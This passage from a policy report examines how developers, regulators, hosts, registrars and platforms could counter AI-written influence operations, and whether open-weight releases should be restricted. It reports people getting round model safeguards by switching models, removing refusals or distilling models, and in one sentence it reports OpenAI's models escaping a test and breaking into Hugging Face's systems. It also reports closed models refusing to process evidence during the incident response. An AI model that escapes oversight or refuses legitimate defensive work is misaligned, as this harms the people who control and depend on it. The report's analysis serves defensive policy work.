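| **A restricts** | A +1, B +1 | A −4, B +2 |
| **A does not restrict** | A +2, B −4 | A 0, B 0 |

Both providers do better if both restrict than if neither does. But A earns more by not restricting, whatever B does: 2 instead of 1 if B restricts, and 0 instead of −4 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so neither restricts. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

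A penalty for not restricting can change the outcome. If B restricts, any penalty above 1 makes it worthwhile for A to restrict too. If B doesn't, the penalty has to exceed 4. Keeping an agreement together therefore takes a much smaller penalty than persuading the first company to restrict. A coalition could write a standard that takes effect only when enough developers have signed, so that no developer has to restrict alone.

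Restricting influence operations probably drives away fewer customers than in this example, because most honest customers never notice a search for linked accounts. If customers worth only half a unit changed provider, A would earn 1 by restricting alongside B and 0.5 by defecting, so the agreement would hold without a penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic already look for the people running these operations without an agreement, which suggests a well-known company gains something by acting alone. A company that journalists rarely write about may gain much less.

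Restrictions can send users elsewhere. Anthropic describes one such case, although it involved copying a model rather than running an influence operation. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. When Fable's safeguards hindered them, they switched to two models whose safeguards they judged weaker: another American company's leading model and Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. A standard therefore also has to cover the older models that a company still sells.

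### When the other developer is different

Now suppose that B publishes its weights, so restricting would mean withholding them and losing 8 units. Restricting alongside A would leave B with a net loss of 5 units, compared with a gain of 2 if it carried on, so only a penalty above 7 would persuade it to restrict. A also has less reason to restrict, because operators can download B's model. B might accept lighter duties, such as publishing test results, but these would do little to stop an influence operation.

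Developers' commercial reasons for releasing weights can change, however. Chinese developers have used open releases to win users abroad, and DigitalToday reports that developers on Hugging Face have built more models on Alibaba's Qwen than on Google's and Meta's models combined. But it also quotes Zhipu's chief executive as saying that customers are moving from their own servers to cloud services, and that the company no longer needs open releases to become known overseas. If other Chinese developers reach the same conclusion, they may stop releasing the weights of their best models, and would then have user accounts they could monitor for misuse.

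Full compliance also gets harder as the number of developers grows. If each of 10 developers has a 95 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is 60 per cent. With 20 developers it is 36 per cent. A single developer that doesn't comply can supply every operator, because its model can be downloaded any number of times. This makes an agreement about short posts almost hopeless, because so many models can write them. An agreement about building software like the Malaysian election platform needs fewer members, because fewer models do that work well.

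A developer may also answer to a government that runs influence operations itself. If Chinese police units did use DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, as the user who planned the Takaichi campaign claimed, DeepSeek and Alibaba could stop them only by acting against their own state. Bad publicity abroad would hardly persuade them to take that risk. Developers in other countries have the same conflict of interest. The US military secretly discouraged people in the Philippines from taking a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 and 2021. The United Arab Emirates funds the Falcon open-weight models, and Anthropic linked one influence operation to Emirati officials. Such developers might still act against private operators and other governments, and a coalition could accept their help in those cases.

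### Pressure from companies, customers and courts

A coalition can expel a member that breaks its rules. An expelled member of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, would lose access to the jailbreaks and other useful information that members exchange. But expulsion has no effect on companies that never joined, which include every Chinese developer. The coalition would also lose a source of referrals, and if the remaining members agreed to stop dealing with the expelled company, they could face a boycott claim. The coalition could instead suspend a member's access to new information until it fixes the problem, a milder penalty that would keep it in contact with the others.

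Publicity can put pressure on a company that never joined the coordination effort, but it easily punishes the wrong companies. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in news stories about AI propaganda largely because they look for operators and publish what they find. A provider that never searches its logs has no findings to report. It would be fairer to test providers with mock propaganda operations and publish the results, because a provider that wasn't looking would do badly.

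Licences are open-weight developers' main legal tool. Meta can end the licence of anyone who uses Llama for disinformation or fake engagement, and can sue if they carry on. But Meta would have to prove which model CopyCop runs to use that right against the network, and then enforce a judgment against people in Moscow. DeepSeek couldn't bring such a case over R1, because the MIT licence allows any use. It couldn't tighten the terms for copies it has already released, though it could choose a stricter licence for its next model.

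Licences are easier to enforce against hosts, which have known addresses and paying customers. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires businesses above a revenue threshold to sign a separate agreement if they resell access, and Moonshot could make account monitoring a condition of signing. Hosts below the threshold would not be covered, nor would operators who run the model themselves.

Governments and large companies can also set conditions when they buy AI services. A ministry could require its supplier to monitor accounts, accept referrals and take part in mock operations. It could require the same of a cloud company that runs open-weight models, whoever developed them. This would put pressure on Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, which want public contracts, but not on a developer that gives its model away and sells nothing to that government.

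Liability works poorly because the harm is spread across many people. A politician defamed by a fake article might sue, but someone who read misleading tweets would struggle to prove any loss and would have to show that a particular model wrote them. An open-weight developer could argue that someone else removed the model's safeguards. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate people for injury, property damage and lost data, not for being misled as voters.

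### What binding law requires

Statutes can reach developers that never agreed to anything. As of December 2026, however, the main AI safety laws mostly deal with other dangers.

| Law | Status | Harm that its main duties address | Do influence operations qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Systemic risks from the most capable models, including harmful manipulation | As a type of risk, yes; individual operations, rarely |
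| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Almost never |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's | Almost never |
| China's generative AI rules | In force since August 2023 | Prohibited content in services offered to the public in mainland China | Some domestic operations; not operations abroad |

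The EU AI Act comes closest to covering influence operations. It places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, and CSIS's *DeepSeek* notes that this threshold applies to both open and closed models. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed it, but the Act still binds any of them that offers a model in the EU.

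CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that providers must always assess under the European Commission's code. The code defines it as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", and emphasises long conversations and people who don't know someone is influencing them. An operation that held thousands of persuasive conversations through fake personas would fit this definition well. The Kenyan tweets would not, partly because a systemic risk has to arise from abilities that only the most capable models have, and much older models could write those tweets.

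Even when the risk qualifies, the duties concern the model more than the operator. A provider that follows the code has to test what the model can do, including how well its safeguards work after fine-tuning, and usually has to bring in outside evaluators. These tests are close to what a shared standard needs, which is a comparison of the model with and without safeguards. However, providers have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

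The code's incident rules are less useful. A provider must tell the authorities about deaths, serious cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure and some breaches of fundamental rights. An operation that profiled European voters with stolen data might count as such a breach, which the provider would have to report within 15 days. But the report would go to regulators, and the rules don't require the provider to warn the next provider the operator uses.

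Open-source models get a partial exemption. Their developers don't have to write technical documentation, supply information to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a systemic risk, so the most capable open-weight models face the full set of duties.

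The exemption also depends on the licence. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) rule out licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence does this for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama doesn't qualify. The same guidelines let a developer forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate. A developer could therefore add a carefully worded ban on covert influence operations to an otherwise open licence without losing the exemption.

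Two other parts of the Act apply more directly to the people who run operations. Since August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI wrote it (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). LKM, the French agency behind thousands of fake news articles, would have had to label them, though it might have claimed the exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. An operator who invents journalists is also unlikely to label its articles. But the rule gives European regulators a simple reason to fine a company they can find. The Act also classes systems designed to influence how people vote as high-risk, though the duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027.

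The Commission's AI Office can demand information, test models, order a provider to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked other companies, but lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. Propaganda cases will have to compete with such investigations for the office's small staff. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

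Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and the first Qwen3 models, into compliance. The AI Office can order a provider to withdraw an open-weight model, but the order can't remove copies from operators' machines.

California's SB 53 requires large developers, including open-weight ones, to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. An influence operation that set off a deadly riot would probably not count, because people were directing it. Amendments in 2026 brought the definition of serious harm in New York's RAISE Act close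 to California's. The RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but the shorter deadline won't help with a network of fake newsrooms, which probably wouldn't meet the definition either.

The United States has no federal equivalent. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable models before release, and ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

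China regulates generative AI more tightly than the United States, but for different reasons. Companies that offer it to the public must block content the government prohibits, such as material it considers a threat to state power or national unity, and many must register their services. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) reported 611 registered services by November 2025. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. A private operator who spreads false stories inside China may well break these rules. But the rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover an operator in Nairobi who downloads Qwen. Chinese regulators are also unlikely to use them against a campaign that Chinese officials ordered.

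### American and Chinese developers

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a coalition without Chinese developers leaves out the models that operators are most likely to download. Relations with these developers were already poor and got worse in September 2026, when Anthropic accused seven of them of illicit distillation. Distillation, or training one model on another's output, is standard practice when the owner agrees, but Anthropic alleges that these companies used networks of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and reasoning without permission.

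Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It counted about 12 million from DeepSeek in 14 days. It also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, while its customers believed they were using Kimi.

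That practice allowed Anthropic to read the forwarded requests. One came from a user, probably connected with the Chinese army, who asked whether a person in surveillance footage was behaving abnormally. An influence operation that ran on Kimi might also have left evidence for investigators in Anthropic's logs. An operator who appeared to have switched from Claude to Kimi could still have been using Claude without knowing it.

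The accused companies and the Chinese government dispute parts of this story. In July, a Moonshot executive denied that the company had distilled rival models and credited Kimi K3's progress to its own design. The next day, a White House official accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable. ComplexDiscovery adds that several researchers doubted there was enough time between Fable's release and K3's completion to copy on that scale. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Beijing rejected similar claims made in a US intelligence advisory that named six Chinese firms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

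Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts because Anthropic holds the logs. It has also faced complaints about its own training data, and paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books (Fortune, 2026). But Anthropic's version of events is detailed, and the separate US accusations are consistent with it.

Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba makes coordination harder whether or not it is true. Anthropic would be reluctant to send investigators' notes to a company it accuses of fraud, and Alibaba would have reason to suspect that a referral was meant to embarrass it. American lawyers would worry too, since the US Treasury secretary has said that sanctions are possible. Anthropic also says that a model trained on Claude's answers doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. If so, copying can spread a closed model's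 abilities without its refusals.

No American provider is publicly known to have sent a Chinese developer a referral about an influence operation. Some information can still pass, though:

- Public reports reach everyone. Alibaba's staff can search their logs for the domains that Anthropic publishes, without either company having to trust the other.
- Hosts can act without the developer. If an operator uses Qwen through an American cloud service, that service has the account and is the right recipient for the referral.
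- The EU AI Office supervises Chinese and American providers alike, and some Chinese developers must appoint a representative in the EU. The office has opened channels for complaints about breaches of the Act, so it would have to agree to pass on warnings about operators as well.

Direct referrals could work in some cases. When Anthropic investigated a network of fraudulent dating apps run from China, it shared its findings with the other AI companies whose models the network had used, although it didn't name those companies. A referral about LKM or the Kenyan operator would be no more sensitive than that. Referrals about campaigns with links to the Chinese state would be more sensitive, because the recipient might have to warn the people running them.

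The Chinese government may also reduce the supply of open-weight models for its own reasons. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that officials discussed limits on both open and closed models with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. As of July 2026, the government had made no decision and published no rule, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Such limits could keep future Chinese models away from foreign operators more effectively than any coalition could, but they would not affect Chinese operators or copies already abroad.

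### Should anyone restrict open releases?

If open-weight developers can't monitor their models and won't withhold them voluntarily, a government could forbid some releases. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) set out the test that much of this debate still uses. It argued that critics should measure marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and older tools such as web search. It said they should also ask how well existing defences work and how easily society could adapt to the new risk. It found that most studies of misuse had not done this.

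By this test, the risk of AI-written propaganda is a weak reason to restrict open models. DCWeekly more than doubled its output with AI, but it appears to have used GPT-3, a closed model. Small open-weight models that are already public can write persuasive posts, and propagandists still need an audience. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring the risks of open models instead of restricting them immediately.

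The comparison with closed models has changed since then. ComplexDiscovery reports that in July 2026, Kimi K3 came within about three points of the best closed model on one index of general ability. Open models can therefore do more of the difficult work, such as building software for fake accounts. They also give operators more reliable access, because a closed model's provider may ban them but nobody can take away an open model. A fair measure of marginal risk has to include the loss of monitoring as well as any gain in ability.

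The choice of baseline also matters, because comparing each new open model only with its predecessor can miss a large cumulative increase in risk. If each model makes an operation 5 per cent more productive than the last one did, no single release looks dangerous, but after ten releases the operation is 63 per cent more productive. The EU's code is partly open to this problem. A model can qualify for lighter duties if it is no riskier than an earlier reference model, and a reference model released before the code need not have gone through the code's full risk assessment. However, the developer must know enough about the reference model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

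Critics of open release emphasise that it is irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. This is a strong argument against releasing the first model with a dangerous new ability, but a much weaker one against releasing another model that can write fake comments, because earlier models that can do this would remain in circulation anyway.

Critics also point out that nobody can trace private use of open models. OpenAI learned of the programme behind the Takaichi campaign only because a user brought status reports to ChatGPT, so better open models could deprive investigators of evidence even if they don't make propaganda more persuasive. Defenders of open release can rightly answer that investigators can still find operators through the websites and social media accounts they have to use, but those traces rarely reveal who gave the orders.

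One argument for open release is that it helps research and defence. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack, because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. A closed model could also refuse a researcher studying influence operations who asks for sample propaganda to train a detector. Closed providers could solve this by giving vetted researchers fewer restrictions, but they would then decide who counts as a researcher.

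Another argument for open weights is that they support competition by keeping customers from depending on a single supplier. That same month, 77 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, made this argument in a letter asking the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Many signatories would profit from such a policy. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people use to run these models. Anthropic, which did not sign, would profit from weaker open competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Both sides have commercial interests, which is a good reason to have someone else run those tests.

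The argument about speech is hardest to dismiss when it concerns influence operations. OpenAI forbids political campaigning at scale, so a small party that wants help with its leaflets has to go elsewhere. If only a few closed providers existed and they all adopted that rule, the party would have nowhere to go. Governments can also put pressure on those few companies. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to a model by nationality, which an analyst told Fortune (2026) was the first order of its kind. Users can compare several open models and retrain one they dislike, which they can't do with a closed provider's policy. Developers still have some influence, since an open model can carry its developer's political slant.

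If influence operations were the only concern, a general ban on open releases would therefore do far more harm than good. It would take useful tools from researchers, small companies and legitimate campaigners, while operators would keep the models they already have. A narrower rule would be easier to defend, under which a government could delay a release if tests with the refusals removed showed that the model could run a whole operation with little human help and that no existing open model could do the same. Even Claude Mythos Preview needed a person to direct most operational steps when Anthropic tested it. Open-weight models have been only months behind closed ones, so evaluators should prepare those tests before any model can run an operation largely on its own.

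## What can be done once a model's weights are public

Developers can't recall published weights. Every download is a complete, working copy, and releasing a corrected version doesn't change it. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan, a language model that its creator had trained on an offensive message board and used to run bots there. People had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times, and copies kept circulating elsewhere.

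Old copies of a model stay useful for propaganda because even old, small models can write it persuasively. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits per parameter. A home computer that runs it at 50 tokens a second can write 72,000 posts a day, at 60 tokens per post. An old model loses some of its value for hacking as software companies fix the flaws covered in its training data, but no similar fix protects readers from propaganda.

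But an influence operation also needs websites, accounts, an audience and money. Other companies supply most of these, and they can refuse to.

### Libraries that store models

Hugging Face can see who uploads a model, how they describe it and how often people download it, but not what anyone does with a copy afterwards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which mean that someone has removed the model's refusals. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to damage computer systems or break into them, but the company evidently tolerates the removal of refusals.

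In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other altered models stayed up, including one advertised as refusing only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何's *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (2026). Hugging Face seems to have responded more to the advertising than to what the model could do, so an uploader could avoid removal by writing a less explicit description. Nobody appears to have documented the removal of a model because of an influence operation.

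Security experts disagree about whether libraries should remove more models with their refusals stripped out. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a tool for stripping out refusals, told reporters that most demand comes from legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks. Removing these models would do little to prevent propaganda, because anyone can run a tool like Heretic on an ordinary model, and the small models that Olejnik tested never refused to play political personas.

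### Companies that run open models for customers

A company that hosts a model processes every prompt its users send, and the large hosts' rules already cover influence operations. As of 2025, Amazon's responsible AI policy banned intentional disinformation and attempts to get around safety filters. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services banned deceptive content likely to harm the public interest, along with fake accounts and other inauthentic activity. Hugging Face, which also rents out machines to run models, banned intentionally deceptive content, including disinformation.

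All three companies also let customers import models they have altered. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, accepts customers' own versions of several popular open-weight models. The rules therefore restrict how customers use a model, and enforcing them depends on someone checking that use.

Bedrock did not store prompts by default, and Amazon described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no person reading what customers wrote. Businesses with confidential data want this privacy, but a host that receives a referral containing the domain of a fake news site may have no log to search. One compromise would be to keep only hashes of the web domains that appear in prompts, for perhaps 90 days. The host could then check a referral against the hashes without storing anyone's text.

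None of the three appears to have published a case of catching an influence operation that used an open-weight model on its service. Evidence about fake nudes, which are much easier to recognise than covert propaganda, is not encouraging. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reported a European watchdog's findings that only 3 per cent of the image tools it studied on Hugging Face had any moderation, and that seven of nine leading ones would undress a woman in a photograph on request.

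### Servers and identity checks

An operator can instead rent a bare machine and install the model there. The cloud company then knows who pays, which IP addresses connect and how hard the machine is working. But it normally doesn't look at the customer's files, and a small language model looks much like any other GPU job. The company can shut the machine down after a tip, but is unlikely to find the operation without one. If the operator owns the computer, no cloud company is in a position to monitor it or turn it off.

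Governments have considered making cloud companies check their customers' identities. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses from foreign customers, but it had not finalised the rule by the end of 2025. Some model providers have introduced identity checks voluntarily. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government ID before they could use certain advanced models through its API.

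Identity checks would make it harder for one person to open many accounts. The Bangladeshi operator would have needed 29 identities instead of 29 email addresses. But operators can hire people with genuine documents. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa describe more than 550 fake accounts that amplified divisive posts around the Dutch election of October 2025, at least 225 of which were traceable to Nigeria (*Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X*). Someone who can recruit account operators in another country can probably also recruit people to pass an ID check.

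The checks also create new risks for honest users. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID images of about 70,000 users through a contractor. A dissident or a journalist's source has good reason not to give an AI host a passport scan. Small hosts would also struggle to pay for the checks. At $2 each, checking 50,000 trial users would cost a host $100,000 before any of them had bought anything.

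Exempting customers who use little computing power from identity checks makes sense if the aim is to catch people training very large models. But it would also exempt nearly every influence operation, since one home computer can generate 72,000 posts a day. The checks are probably more useful on people who buy political adverts or register social media accounts in bulk.

Some server companies ignore complaints about their customers. Alice, which sells online-safety services, says these "bulletproof" hosts help keep operations online after bans. In May 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark Industries, a company accused of being one. Recorded Future later reported that Stark had moved much of its infrastructure to new names before the sanctions took effect.

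Even a strike on a data centre may not stop an influence operation. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined viral claims that strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots, and found no notable decline in bot activity. The bots may never have depended on Yandex, so this is weak evidence about how losing servers affects an operation.

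### Domain registrars

A registrar, which sells web domains, sees the buyer's stated name, the payment and the time of purchase. These details can be enough to spot a group of sites like LKM's, even if the operator runs a private model.

Registrars have little duty to act against these sites. Since April 2024, their contracts with ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, have required them to deal with phishing, malware and similar technical abuse, but not with invented political stories. A newspaper can challenge a domain that imitates its name, but a typical case takes about two months, and CopyCop was averaging more than one new site a day in early 2025. Courts can move faster. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 domains from Doppelganger, a Russian operation that copied the websites of real newspapers.

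Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* reports that when a CopyCop domain goes offline, copies appear elsewhere, often on the same ranges of IP addresses. Removing domains one at a time therefore achieves little, but a web host that recognises the shared addresses might remove a whole group. Recorded Future advises governments to monitor domain registrations and hosting for such groups before the sites gain readers.

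Suspending a domain takes an entire publication offline, and a registrar has no journalists to judge whether a small, partisan site is fake. It should therefore probably act only on technical evidence that the site belongs to a known network, and leave judgements about the articles to courts.

### Operation Overload and social media platforms

Operation Overload is the best evidence on whether platforms can contain an operation without controlling the models it uses. This Russian-aligned operation, also known as Matryoshka and Storm-1679, has imitated news outlets and public figures since 2023. It also emails its own fakes to journalists and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, because even a debunking publicizes the fake. CheckFirst's report *Operation Overload*, written with the research group Reset Tech, recorded over 700 such emails from September 2024 onwards.

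AI helped the operation produce more content. According to Gilbert, in *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, the researchers counted 230 pieces in the year to June 2024 and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025, more than three times as many a month. They traced some of the images to Flux, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, which publishes the weights of several versions. The company told Gilbert that its safeguards include metadata that identifies AI images, but the images the researchers reviewed had none, and anyone can remove metadata by taking a screenshot.

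Platforms' responses varied widely, and changed within months:

| Period | What researchers measured | Bluesky | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to May 2025 | Fake accounts removed (CheckFirst and Reset Tech) | 65% | All 13 accounts found | "Minimal action" |
| January to March 2025 | Sampled posts removed (ISD) | n/a | n/a | 20% |
| April to June 2025 | Sampled posts removed (ISD) | Over 90% | Over 90% | 73% |

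The later figures come from *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), and are based on about 300 accounts that ISD had linked to the operation. They suggest that the familiar contrast between an active Bluesky and an idle X was fair in early 2025 but soon out of date. However, the two sets of figures measure different things, and neither could include unrecognised accounts.

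Removal can also come too late. The 13 TikTok accounts collected 3 million views before TikTok restricted them. It is unclear how many of those viewers were real, because the operation appears to use bots to inflate its numbers. ISD found little sign of genuine engagement even with the posts that stayed up, so removals were only part of the reason for the operation's small reach.

The operation was still running in 2026. *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026) found 269 posts on X about Germany's state and municipal elections, published on 21 days between 24 June and 1 September. One post went from nine views just after publication to 114,600 a few minutes later. Another post, the only one from an account with two followers, got 110,200 views and no comments. A researcher told DW, the German broadcaster, that the reach of such videos was "mostly inauthentic". Nobody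 appears to have published a removal rate for 2026, but the platforms seem to have contained the operation without making its operators give up.

The operators' habits are easier to detect than their prose. They posted only from Monday to Friday, and published 61 per cent of the German posts between 3 p.m. and 7 p.m. They usually wrote one sentence and tagged a long list of news organisations. Only seven of the 269 posts were in German. A platform can look for this behaviour whichever model wrote the text or voiced the video. Bluesky already relies mainly on behavioural and technical signs to find influence operations. According to its transparency report, it removed 3,619 accounts for suspected involvement in 2025, and it attributes most of them to state-aligned actors, including some probably in Russia (Bluesky, 2026).

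Larger removals are harder to interpret. In October 2026, X suspended more than 13,000 accounts that it connected with three suspected operations linked to Iran, Russia and China (Grenada Chronicle, *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the suspensions dealt with most of the problem without knowing how many accounts the operations had or how quickly they replaced them. Part of the network that Voltsichina and van der Noordaa found around the Dutch election was still in use on X during Hungary's election the following April.

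Platforms also rely heavily on outsiders to find accounts. DRI, an organisation that monitors elections, reported 735 TikTok accounts that impersonated parties or candidates in five elections, and TikTok removed 78.9 per cent of them. In Germany, TikTok removed 111 accounts after DRI reported them and 16 on its own initiative. StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, found that TikTok removed fake activity from the posts researchers reported, but similar activity continued on other posts.

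DiResta (2026) warns in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that shrinking access to data makes it harder to check whether a disruption has worked. The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Authorities can speed up removals when a platform cooperates. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, reports that an agreement between Moldova's police and TikTok cut the time to block a suspicious account from three days to three hours. Telegram ignored the police's requests.

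### Moving to weaker platforms

Operators who run their own model still can't avoid distribution companies, but they can move to a company or service that does less to stop them. IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a Russian network called Portal Kombat switched to creating accounts on independent servers that use the AT Protocol, the system behind Bluesky. It had previously spent more than a year on ActivityPub, the system behind Mastodon. Anyone can run an AT Protocol server, and some have open registration and perhaps nobody monitoring them.

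Bluesky can hide or remove this material on its own service, but it can't close an account on someone else's server. The problem resembles the one with open weights, except that each server is still online and has an administrator investigators can contact. A shared list of abused servers would help, but both Bluesky and the independent administrators would need to receive it.

Operators also use other people's identities to look trustworthy. Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2026) found in *Operation Overload* that the operation used the names of political candidates and university staff who had not yet joined Bluesky. A Russian operation has also hijacked existing Bluesky accounts, according to ISD's *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda*. A rule that restricts only new accounts would miss hijacked ones.

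### Adverts, payments and sanctions

Companies that sell adverts can stop an operation before anyone sees its message because they know who paid, which audience the buyer chose and where the advert leads. They still miss a lot. CheckFirst, Reset Tech and AI Forensics found that the Social Design Agency, a Russian company behind Doppelganger, had placed more than 8,000 political adverts on Facebook after the EU sanctioned it in July 2023. Meta earned about $338,000 from them. Recorded Future (2025) also found an operation reaching Moldovans through adverts on Meta.

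Meta could take tougher action against an agency that sells fake political accounts, using much the same methods it uses against "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images. Its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* describes suing one company and sending legal demands to others over adverts for these apps. Meta also shares the apps' web addresses through Lantern.

Banks and card companies can see payments for domains, phone numbers and hired amplification. Each payment looks like an ordinary business expense, so a payment company usually needs somebody else to name the operator before it can act. Operators can also pay through intermediaries or in cryptocurrency.

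Sanctions can identify organisations that support AI misuse. At the end of 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the Moscow think tank that supports CopyCop, accusing it of building its own server for AI tools partly to avoid foreign web hosts that would block it. CopyCop then set up more than 300 sites in the first nine months of 2025. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes the network, also known as Storm-1516, as still active in September 2026.

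Sanctions didn't stop CopyCop, though nobody knows how large it would have grown without them. They probably work better on an agency in France or Turkey, which needs local banks and other clients, than on an organisation in Moscow that gets money from military intelligence.

### One operation, run twice

Suppose a consultancy takes money to discredit a mayor before an election. It plans two fake local news sites, 200 social media accounts and $5,000 of adverts, and it wants an open-weight model that won't refuse its requests.

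In the first version, it uploads the altered model to a host and uses it to write the articles, the posts and a weekly report to the client. After a month, a social media platform notices that the accounts share links within seconds of each other, and sends one site's domain to the host. The host finds the domain in its logs, along with the second site and the client's name. It bans the consultancy, which downloads the model again and resumes work within a day or two, but investigators now know about both sites and who paid for them.

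In the second version, the consultancy runs the same model on a computer in its office. The platform notices the same accounts and removes them. It can warn the registrar, the web host and the advert seller, but no company has a log of the articles being written. Investigators may miss the second site and probably never learn who the client was.

| What the consultancy needs | Who can intervene if a host runs the model | Who can intervene if the model is on its own machine |
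|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | The library and the host | The library, but only before the download |
| Articles and posts | The host, if it keeps logs | **Nobody** |
| Two domains | The registrar, or a court | The same |
| Websites that stay online | The web host | The same, or the internet provider if the consultancy serves the sites itself |
| 200 accounts | The social media platforms | The same |
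| Adverts | The advert seller and the payment company | The same |
| The client's money | The bank, or a government through sanctions | The same |

Without a model host, investigators lose more of their knowledge about an operation than of their ability to interrupt it. The loss would be greater for an operation that needs no fake accounts or websites. For example, a consultancy that ghost-wrote testimony for a real person to deliver at the UN could use a private model and leave almost nothing for the companies in the lower rows of the table to find.

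### Should resilience come first?

If capable models will stay available whatever anyone does, effort may be better spent on making society harder to manipulate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take roughly this view of AI risks in general. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and favour a "broad portfolio of defenses". They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and think it must become central. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that removing safeguards can be cheap. Defences that don't depend on those safeguards still work after they are removed.

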